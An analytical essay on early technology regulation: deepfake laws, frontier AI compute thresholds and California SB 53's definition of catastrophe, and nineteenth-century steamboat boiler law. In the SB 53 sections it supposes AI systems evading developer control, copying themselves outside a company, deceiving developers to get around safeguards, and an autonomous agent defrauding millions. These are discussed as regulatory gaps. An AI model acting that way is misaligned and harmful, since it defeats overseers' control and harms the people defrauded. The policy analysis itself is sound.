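Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. xAI, Grok's developer, first restricted image generation on X to paying customers and then said it would stop Grok from depicting real people in revealing clothes.

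The case exposed two gaps in the Take It Down Act. A picture of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside its definition of an intimate image, however humiliating she finds it. The Act also covers people who publish intimate images and websites that host them, but it does not specifically require the company that supplies the software to prevent such images. In 2019 one website needed 250 photographs and two days to make a deepfake, but by 2026 anyone could make one from a single photograph in seconds, which made the supplier a much more useful target for regulation.

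California's *Assembly Bill No. 621*, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, strengthened the state's 2019 law on sexual deepfakes. The bill extended liability to companies that provide services to websites for making fake nudes, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Fraud by voice and video

None of the four laws of 2019 dealt with fraud, although Ajder and colleagues described a possible case from March of that year. The head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary because he thought he recognised his German boss's voice on the phone. The firm's insurer blamed AI, but nobody released a recording that could confirm it.

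Later cases were much larger. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes. The loss was bigger than any the election laws could plausibly have prevented by then. But stealing money by impersonating someone was already a serious crime in every state, so the case does not show that legislators should have written a deepfake law about fraud instead. Better checks before large payments would probably have protected these companies more than another offence.

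### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

Judging the election laws requires knowing how often campaigns use AI, how often they use it to deceive, and whether the deception changes anyone's vote. The best evidence from 2024 is about deception. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in Wired magazine's database from that year's elections around the world.

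"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were attempts at political deception.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor. They also cite a count of false claims about the American election in which cheap fakes, such as slowed-down clips and misleading edits, were seven times as common as AI-made content. In their view, the hard part of spreading a falsehood is reaching people willing to believe it, and AI does little to help with that.

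The best-known American case was a telephone message in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, which Biden won easily. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the message in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him received a $6 million federal fine under existing rules on automated calls, though a jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. Texas's law would not have covered the message even in Texas, because it applies only to video.

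Journalists compiled the review's database, so it omits fakes that nobody noticed or that circulated only in private messages. The review also does not measure whether the fakes changed votes. Perhaps the most plausible case of a fake affecting a result is Slovakia's election in September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss how to rig the election. His party lost by about five points, but nobody has been able to show how many voters the recording influenced.

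Deceptive deepfakes may also have been rare because campaigns feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that political consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious for these reasons. If American campaigns reasoned the same way, the laws may have helped keep the harm small. The study did not examine American campaigns, so it cannot show that they did.

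### California's second attempt

In September 2024 California passed two stricter election laws. One required large platforms to block or label deceptive material about candidates and elections. The other banned people from distributing such material in the 120 days before an election and let anyone who received it sue.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire, challenged both laws within a day. That July he had posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He had labelled it a parody, but Newsom said such videos should be illegal. X and the video site Rumble later brought their own cases against the platform law.

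Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against the state twice in August 2025. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred California from enforcing the platform law against X and Rumble, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws.

The ban on distribution failed because of the First Amendment. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling reason to act. But a state that restricts political speech must use the least restrictive means available. The law punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not flattering ones, and it required no proof of actual harm. Mendez suggested narrower options, such as banning false statements about when and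 where to vote, or letting only candidates who had actually been harmed sue.

California's 2019 law had some of the limits that Mendez wanted. It lets only the candidate sue, requires strong evidence, exempts satire completely and leaves Section 230 unchanged. It might still not survive a challenge, because it too restricts political speech and the EFF's complaint about vagueness still applies. California appealed in September 2025. Kohls's side filed its answer on the platform law in March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers.

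### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 more than half the states had laws on election deepfakes. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most of them only require campaigns to disclose the use of AI. In it, Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, warns lawmakers that they will be "addressing yesterday's problems". There was still no federal law on AI in elections, and Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* found no consensus among the states.

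Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in 2026, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). This implies that they spent about $60,000 in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90 per cent of the ads.

By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent carried no disclosure, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Some used AI only for background scenes that a campaign would once have bought from a picture library. Others used it to fabricate statements by opponents, including a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

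These figures measure the use of AI in political ads, not whether the ads deceived anyone or changed votes. An unlabeled ad may be neither deceptive nor illegal, since an artificial sunset misleads nobody about a candidate and some states require no label. Most of the $187 million went to showing the ads, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that reaching an audience still costs much more than making a fake.

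The legislators of 2019 were therefore about seven years early on the use of AI in campaigns. They may also have been right about deception, which the fake monologue suggests had become a normal campaign tactic by 2026. Nobody has yet shown that deepfakes changed the result of an American election, the harm legislators feared most. An early law can still be useful if it is narrow and someone has to review it, and California's first election law met both conditions better than the less cautious laws that imposed broad bans.

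This case only partly fits the pattern of a misdirected first rule. Sexual deepfakes were the larger harm from the start, and legislators in two states knew about them and acted. The focus on elections may have delayed action elsewhere. Texas made election deepfakes a crime in 2019 but did not criminalize sexual ones until 2023, and Congress did not do so until 2025.

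## Compute thresholds and the definition of catastrophe in frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws apply to the developers of the most capable AI models. Unlike the first laws on sexual deepfakes, which were written when deepfakes were already hurting people, they deal with disasters that had not yet happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with the help of an AI model. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

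All three states use the same compute threshold to determine which developers their laws cover. The threshold is a number of training operations above which an AI model falls under the law. The states also define catastrophe in almost the same words, with a minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage.

### How to count training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to text. During training, a computer shows the model a huge amount of text, split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. All of this is arithmetic, and each addition or multiplication counts as one operation.

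Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six. The six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, about two to predict the token and about four to work out the adjustments. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. The threshold in the three state laws is 10²⁶ operations, more than 300 times as many.

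Legislators use the number of training operations as a proxy for what a model can do, because models generally become more capable when developers train them with more compute. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but it cannot know the model's test scores until afterwards. Because that much compute is expensive, the threshold excludes universities and most start-ups. The number is harder for outsiders to check, since they have to estimate it or trust the developer.

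The compute threshold in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the first training run plus any later fine-tuning, which is further training for particular purposes, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A small company that makes minor changes to another developer's very large model therefore does not become a frontier developer, even if its changes remove the model's safeguards.

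### Who the laws cover

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the figure of 10²⁶ to American policy by requiring companies to tell the government about models trained with more than that number of computing operations.

| Rule | Which models or developers it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
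| EU AI Act | Strictest duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵, with exceptions in both directions | These duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ that also cost over $100 million to train | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
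| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | In force from January 2027 |

The executive order set a much lower threshold for biological models out of concern that a small specialised model could help someone make a dangerous microbe. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold is highly capable, but the developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can add a smaller model that is as capable as those above the threshold.

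According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, an early version of SB 1047 had a similar provision, which covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed it in 2024 after technology companies and trade associations objected. The companies had a fair point about certainty, since a developer might not have known whether the law applied until it had tested the finished model.

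A different problem with SB 1047 was its cost condition, which would have excluded large models as they became cheaper to train, even though they were no less dangerous. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that training with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million by 2029. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the $100 million.

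New York's RAISE Act began with the same pair of conditions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue-based one.

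### DeepSeek R1 and the threshold

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In tests of mathematics and programming it roughly matched o1, a leading OpenAI model. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model called V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

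6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added much less compute than training V3 had used. R1's total training compute was therefore about a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold and about a third of the EU's.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for expert advice on frontier AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, along with QwQ-32B, a still smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. SB 53 was an attempt to put the study's recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Yet the law's definition of a frontier model leaves out R1.

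This shows that the threshold can miss a highly capable model, but it doesn't show that R1 was dangerous. R1 was good at mathematics and programming, and a model would need more than that to help cause a disaster. The legislature also deliberately left out models from smaller companies and models behind the frontier, writing in SB 53 that they might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law.

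### Cheaper training, longer reasoning and distillation

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Patel and Han (2026) measured this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by combining the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text datasets available that year. They trained small models on the combinations and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

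Patel and Han found that the two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of roughly 44-fold, or nearly a doubling of efficiency each year. If the same rate had held for the largest models since the 2023 executive order, a developer in late 2026 could have used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶.

The true figure could be quite different, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold. Patel and Han suspect that carefully chosen text matters less for large models, but Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improved methods help more as training runs grow. In either case, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

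Reasoning models also weaken the proxy. They write out a long chain of working before answering a difficult question, and they often do better with more time. None of the laws counts the many operations this takes, because they happen after training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models.

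Distillation, or training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, can also move capabilities below the threshold. The smaller model learns much of what the larger one can do at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek did this with R1, using about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models. SB 53 counts the operations a developer uses to train the smaller model, but not those used earlier to train the larger one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped that provision.

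### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of its progress, called pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts unseen text after it has learned from a huge collection of text but before reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

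OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

The implications for compute thresholds depend on what caused the improvement. If OpenAI used far more compute, the increase would show up in a count of operations. If it found better methods, the same number of operations now produces a stronger model, and the threshold has become a worse proxy for capability. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee giving a personal view calls loss "directionally much better than just compute" because so much recent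 progress seems to come from efficiency.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, gw argues, and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. In that case the sudden fall was partly a matter of catching up, and some of it came from extra operations that a threshold would count. OpenAI's figures cannot settle the question, because they show the loss of each model but not how much compute it took.

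Pretraining loss also has a weakness as a basis for rules, because it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which SB 53's count of operations includes. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He released his own company's loss figures but wants any limit to make up for what they miss. If a rule capped only loss, companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

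Broader measures of capability did not speed up in the same way in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer answers. If that is right, neither operations nor loss can fully predict what a model can do when it has time to reason.

### The threshold as a first filter

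Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms because, in their view, the thresholds only determine who has to look for danger. SB 53 requires large developers to decide which capabilities could lead to a catastrophe and to test for them. It does not treat a model as dangerous just because it used 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", because every law must specify whom it covers.

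Newsom warned in his veto message that small, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. *Boiler Wrecks* reports that Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, replied that such models are practically out of reach of any regulation. That is plausible for a model someone trains in secret on a few rented computers, but much less convincing for R1, which came from a well-known company and attracted worldwide attention.

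The threshold's role as a first filter also supports setting it lower than the states did. Covering a harmless model means some testing and paperwork for its developer, while missing a dangerous one could lead to deaths, so a filter should err towards covering too many models. By that standard, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is the better choice. It would still have missed R1, but the Commission could have added that model individually.

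Even the higher threshold will cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the best models then available. Whether the law should cover them depends on if the danger comes from a model's capabilities or from its lead over other models. A model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if other models are better at it.

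Revenue tests help small companies but do nothing about models that the compute threshold misses. Under the state laws, a developer's revenue matters only if it exceeds 10²⁶ operations, so DeepSeek would have been exempt with R1 regardless of its earnings. A start-up with billions in investment but nothing yet to sell would face only the lighter duties, however powerful its model.

Another option is to regulate the developer as a whole. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company rather than each model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power a company uses for research explains much of its recent progress, which would favour rules that restrict that power. A company can run thousands of experiments that together use enormous amounts of compute,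 even if no single model reaches 10²⁶. A rule based on the company's total would cover these experiments and be harder to avoid by splitting work among several models, but it could still miss a small company with a very efficient method.

### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

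1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in the value of shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

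Under SB 53, an event counts as a catastrophe only if one of the three kinds of behaviour leads to the casualties or the damage. A model that breaks into a company's computers and causes only $10 million of damage has not caused a catastrophe, even though the break-in is on the list of behaviours. Some summaries make the definition sound much broader. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the casualties and the three kinds of behaviour as four separate possibilities.

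New York's original Act used the standard of "critical harm", which required at least 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The amended text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's numbers, single-incident condition and three behaviours. Illinois's definition is virtually identical to both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

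California also started with a threshold of 100 people. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes an earlier draft of SB 53, under which the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later broadened the definition by halving the casualty threshold, but narrowed it by keeping only the words "single incident".

### Harms outside the definition

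Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, tricks two million people into sending it $600 each. The total loss is $1.2 billion, and theft by deception is on California's list. The earlier draft would clearly have covered this as a scheme. Under the final wording, a developer could argue that it was two million separate incidents, each far below $1 billion.

Slow harms are even harder to fit into the definition. If conversations with a chatbot worsened the mental illness of thousands of people over several years, there would be no single incident, and the chatbot would probably have done none of the three things on the list. Leaded petrol, which harmed many people a little at a time, would not have met the definition either.

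The definition also treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. It covers a model that helps a person make a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without human oversight. If a model could help a person shut down a city's hospitals through their computers, the developer would not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk as long as the person stayed in charge, no matter how many patients died. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to the attacker.

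*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the harms of using AI into six groups: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. California's definition deals almost entirely with security threats. It would not cover an unfair benefits program like the Dutch one, no matter how many families the program ruined.

SB 53 partly covers models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use as well as its release, and large developers have to assess the risks of internal use. But they have to publish a report only when they make a model available to others. The state receives summaries of the internal risks in confidence, so the public may not know that a powerful model exists. This matters more now that AI companies use their best models to help build the next ones.

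### Disagreements about the target

Some critics think catastrophe is the wrong thing to regulate. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used for important decisions or with sensitive data. *Boiler Wrecks* also cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued that the bill should have targeted people who misuse AI instead of those who develop it. On this view, legislators focused on imagined disasters while ordinary uses of AI were already hurting people.

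Other state laws weaken this criticism. Curl and Rozenshtein report that American states passed almost 150 laws on AI in 2025, and according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. Frontier laws therefore did not stop legislators from working on everyday harms. But passing a law does not guarantee protection. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, then postponed it until at least June 2026.

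Others worry most about losing control of AI, and fear that the laws will apply too late. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people directing the work. Pachocki suggests that companies agree on limits and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Both are concerned with how fast models improve inside a company, long before anyone is hurt.

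SB 53 mentions a model that evades control only as a possible cause of mass casualties or huge losses. If a model copied itself to a computer outside the company and nobody was injured, this would not count as a critical safety incident under the law's loss-of-control category, which requires death or bodily injury. It would count if the model had deceived its developer to get around safeguards in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That exception is valuable because it covers one warning sign before a disaster, but a model could escape through a simple security flaw without deceiving anyone.

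Supporters of the laws think they are right to focus narrowly on catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigned for SB 53, argues that governments need companies to disclose what their models can do and how they manage the worst risks. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists a large trade union and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent body that reviews California's government, among the law's supporters. Courts and regulators can often correct a biased hiring program after people complain, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. Waiting for evidence of harm, as American officials did with leaded petrol, would work poorly against a danger that might do most of its damage the first time.

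Lawmakers also had a political reason to write a narrower law. SB 1047 covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, a category with no clear limits, and would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which required less of companies and defined its terms more tightly.

There are strong reasons to focus on extreme harm, but they don't justify requiring that the harm come from a single incident. A billion dollars stolen over six months is as large a loss as a billion stolen in a day, and an AI agent that works quietly may be harder to stop than one that causes an obvious disaster. California could have kept the words "scheme, or course of conduct" without extending the law to bias, privacy or unemployment.

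## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases run from the Red Flag Act of 1865 to the frontier AI laws of 2025. The table lists the answers to the opening section's four questions for each case.

| First rule | Harm the drafters named | What they knew of the later harm | How large each harm proved | Could anyone change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road locomotives, 1865 | Frightened horses, blocked lanes, worn roads | Nothing; the petrol car did not exist | Some fatal accidents, against 7,305 road deaths in 1930 | Only Parliament, which did so in 1878 and 1896 |
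| Leaded petrol, 1926 | Poisoning of workers who made or mixed the additive | Experts warned of slow poisoning but could not prove it | 11 to 19 plant deaths, against an estimated 824 million lost IQ points | Nobody had the job |
| Reactor cooling, 1973 | A break in the largest pipe | Studies and a near miss soon pointed to small leaks and operator error | No such break so far; one reactor destroyed, with little radiation released | Yes, but the agency was slow |
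| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | An epidemic from an escaped laboratory bacterium | They knew of weapons, but not of later work on flu | No demonstrated harm from the bacteria; the other risks are hard to measure | Yes, after a first revision that took thirty months |
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Children seeing pornography | Some warning about data, little about recommendation systems | Both grew, and nobody has a good way to rank them | Only Congress, which made one major exception, in 2018 |
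| EU AI Act, proposed 2021 | Unfair decisions by predictive software | General-purpose models existed, but few people used them | Tens of thousands of families hurt in one scandal; too early to compare | Yes, within limits |
| Deepfake laws, 2019 | Deceived voters and, in two states, sexual images | Sexual deepfakes had been online since 2017 | No election known to have turned on a deepfake; sexual images in the millions | One law had a sunset clause |
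| Frontier AI laws, 2025 | Mass casualties or $1 billion of damage in a single incident | California's legislators expected that smaller developers might become dangerous | Too early to say | Legislatures can; New York did so before its law took effect |

Only leaded petrol fits the pattern closely. The drafters had a written warning of the later harm but did not address it in the rules, and that harm proved far larger than the harm in the factories. The other cases fit only partly, or we cannot judge them yet. For instance, the reactor rule nominally covered small leaks, and the Communications Decency Act failed mainly because it banned too much.

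Ignorance also explains less than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. The 1865 case is the only one in which nobody foresaw any of the later harm. In most of the others, someone had described at least part of it by the time the rule passed or soon afterwards.

### Why drafters missed the later harm

Some drafters knew of a danger and put off dealing with it. In 1926 the Surgeon General's committee asked for more research on leaded petrol, but nobody was required to do it. Texas waited until 2023 to make sexual deepfakes a crime, four years after its law on election deepfakes.

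People discounted existing research on small leaks and operator error in nuclear reactors. A bigger research budget might have exposed the harm from lead, but it would have done little for reactors, because the problem there was getting the findings to the people who ran the plants.

Other drafters excluded a danger because they thought it belonged in a different law. The NIH committee left biological weapons to an international treaty, and California's legislators left smaller AI developers to a possible future statute. The leaded petrol rules also excluded a danger, but those officials were waiting for evidence, whereas the NIH committee believed the matter was already settled.

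Finally, some technologies arrived or spread after legislators had settled their definitions, including light cars, recommendation systems and cheaper ways to train AI models. The EU's trouble with general-purpose models only partly fits this pattern, because GPT-3 was available before the Commission published its proposal, and the Council then briefly and deliberately exempted such models.

### Steamboats: the right danger and a weak law

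American steamboat law shows that drafters can address the right failure mode and still fail. By the 1820s, boiler explosions were killing passengers on the Mississippi and its tributaries. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states followed within about a decade. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws "virtually ineffective" because each applied only to travel inside one state.

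Engineers did not understand why boilers exploded. A popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then caught fire. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the Institute's researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

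Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the boat's main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fire burning to save time, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. That July, Congress passed its first steamboat safety law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. A local federal judge appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler every six months and give an opinion on whether it was "sound and fit for use". The Act set no test and no pressure limit. The owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, which gave inspectors a reason not to be strict. Inspectors also could not have a financial interest in making engines or boilers, which was sensible but excluded many of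 the people who understood them.

The Act required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. This kept the pressure down but did not replace the missing water. Congress had identified the right harm but only partly addressed its cause, even though the Franklin Institute had finished its experiments two years earlier.

Congress also relied on the courts. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get up to ten years' hard labour, and an owner sued over an explosion had to prove that negligence had not caused it. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

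The second law followed another run of disasters. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before it passed. Figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 deaths from explosions in all of 1852, though they cover just the western rivers. The loss of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson that July, with at least 70 deaths, drew national attention. The boat burned, although *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes the disaster as an explosion, and much of the beginning of the Act deals with fire.

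In the 1852 Act, the U.S. Congress replaced the inspector's opinion with a yearly test. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working limit. A new high-pressure boiler of standard size, with a working limit of 110 pounds per square inch, was tested at 165. The Act also required a reliable supply of water "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which directly addressed the danger at the docks. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Owners no longer paid for inspections. According to *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein 1992), nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system.

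The pressure test was a proxy for danger, like the compute threshold in frontier AI laws, but a much more direct one. It checked whether a particular boiler could hold more pressure than its crew would normally use.

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year and compared this with the number of explosions. Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, as boilermakers improved their methods and more boats had a single owner. The researchers found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect. After 1852, however, the explosion rate fell well below the existing trend, averaging little more than a third of the projected rate from 1853 to 1860.

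Some of the improvement may have had other causes. Pumps that worked while a boat was docked had spread in the years just before the Act, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report that explained the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. But they found no similar drop beginning in 1848 or 1850, so the law probably had an effect of its own.

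Explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853, but the public did not necessarily notice the improvement. In 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained that a great many accidents had happened since the law took effect.

The law still exempted ferries, tugs and steamers under 150 tons, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, and enforcement varied from place to place. In April 1865 a boiler on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, far more than it was designed for, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 probably died. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch the boiler without a fuller repair, but the crew talked him into patching it anyway.

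Congress responded in 1871 by putting one official in charge of the inspection service. *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a later compilation of the law, required this official to "produce a correct and uniform administration" of the rules. Inspectors could now limit passenger numbers, and captains and mates also needed licences. Congress had taken 33 years and three laws to build a working system around a danger it had identified correctly at the start.

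### Where AI rules match the pattern

Five features of the historical cases reappear in early AI rules, though no single AI law has them all.

1. **A triggering scandal.** The Dutch benefits affair gave European legislators a vivid example of unfair software, and the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi did the same for Californians worried about elections.
2. **A proxy some distance from the danger.** The EU relies on a system's intended purpose and the American states on 10²⁶ training operations. Both resemble the 1926 cap on lead per gallon, which did not limit how many gallons people burned.
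3. **Categories drawn from current products.** The EU's high-risk list suits single-purpose programs better than AI agents.
4. **One worst event.** California counts only harm from a single incident, much as reactor regulators concentrated on a single enormous pipe break.
5. **Exclusions that nobody tracks.** California does not count every escape from a developer's control as a safety incident, so the state could miss a warning like the 1977 stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

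The single-incident condition is probably the most worrying of these, because it defines disaster narrowly and officials have only weak information about anything smaller. A proxy does less damage when officials can add cases it misses, as the European Commission can with individual models.

The AI rules differ from the older ones in other ways. No disaster prompted the frontier AI laws, so their drafters were not simply reacting to the last accident. Those laws also require large developers to look for dangers and report on them, whereas the 1926 rules required no testing of the public. The EU added its chapter on general-purpose models before the AI Act passed, and the Commission must review parts of the Act every year. American states have also passed so many AI laws that one may cover a danger that another omits, but the slow harms outside California's definition of catastrophe show that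 this is not guaranteed.

### How much eight cases can prove

Correct warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight, but at the time they are mixed in with many wrong ones. Dickinson quotes a Brooklyn newspaper that warned in 1899 of a "brain-rot contagion" from magazines, and describes Senate hearings in 1954 on whether comic books turned children into criminals. Even Yandell Henderson, who was right about lead building up in city streets, had first raised a false alarm about sudden mania. A government that acted on every such warning would ban many harmless things.

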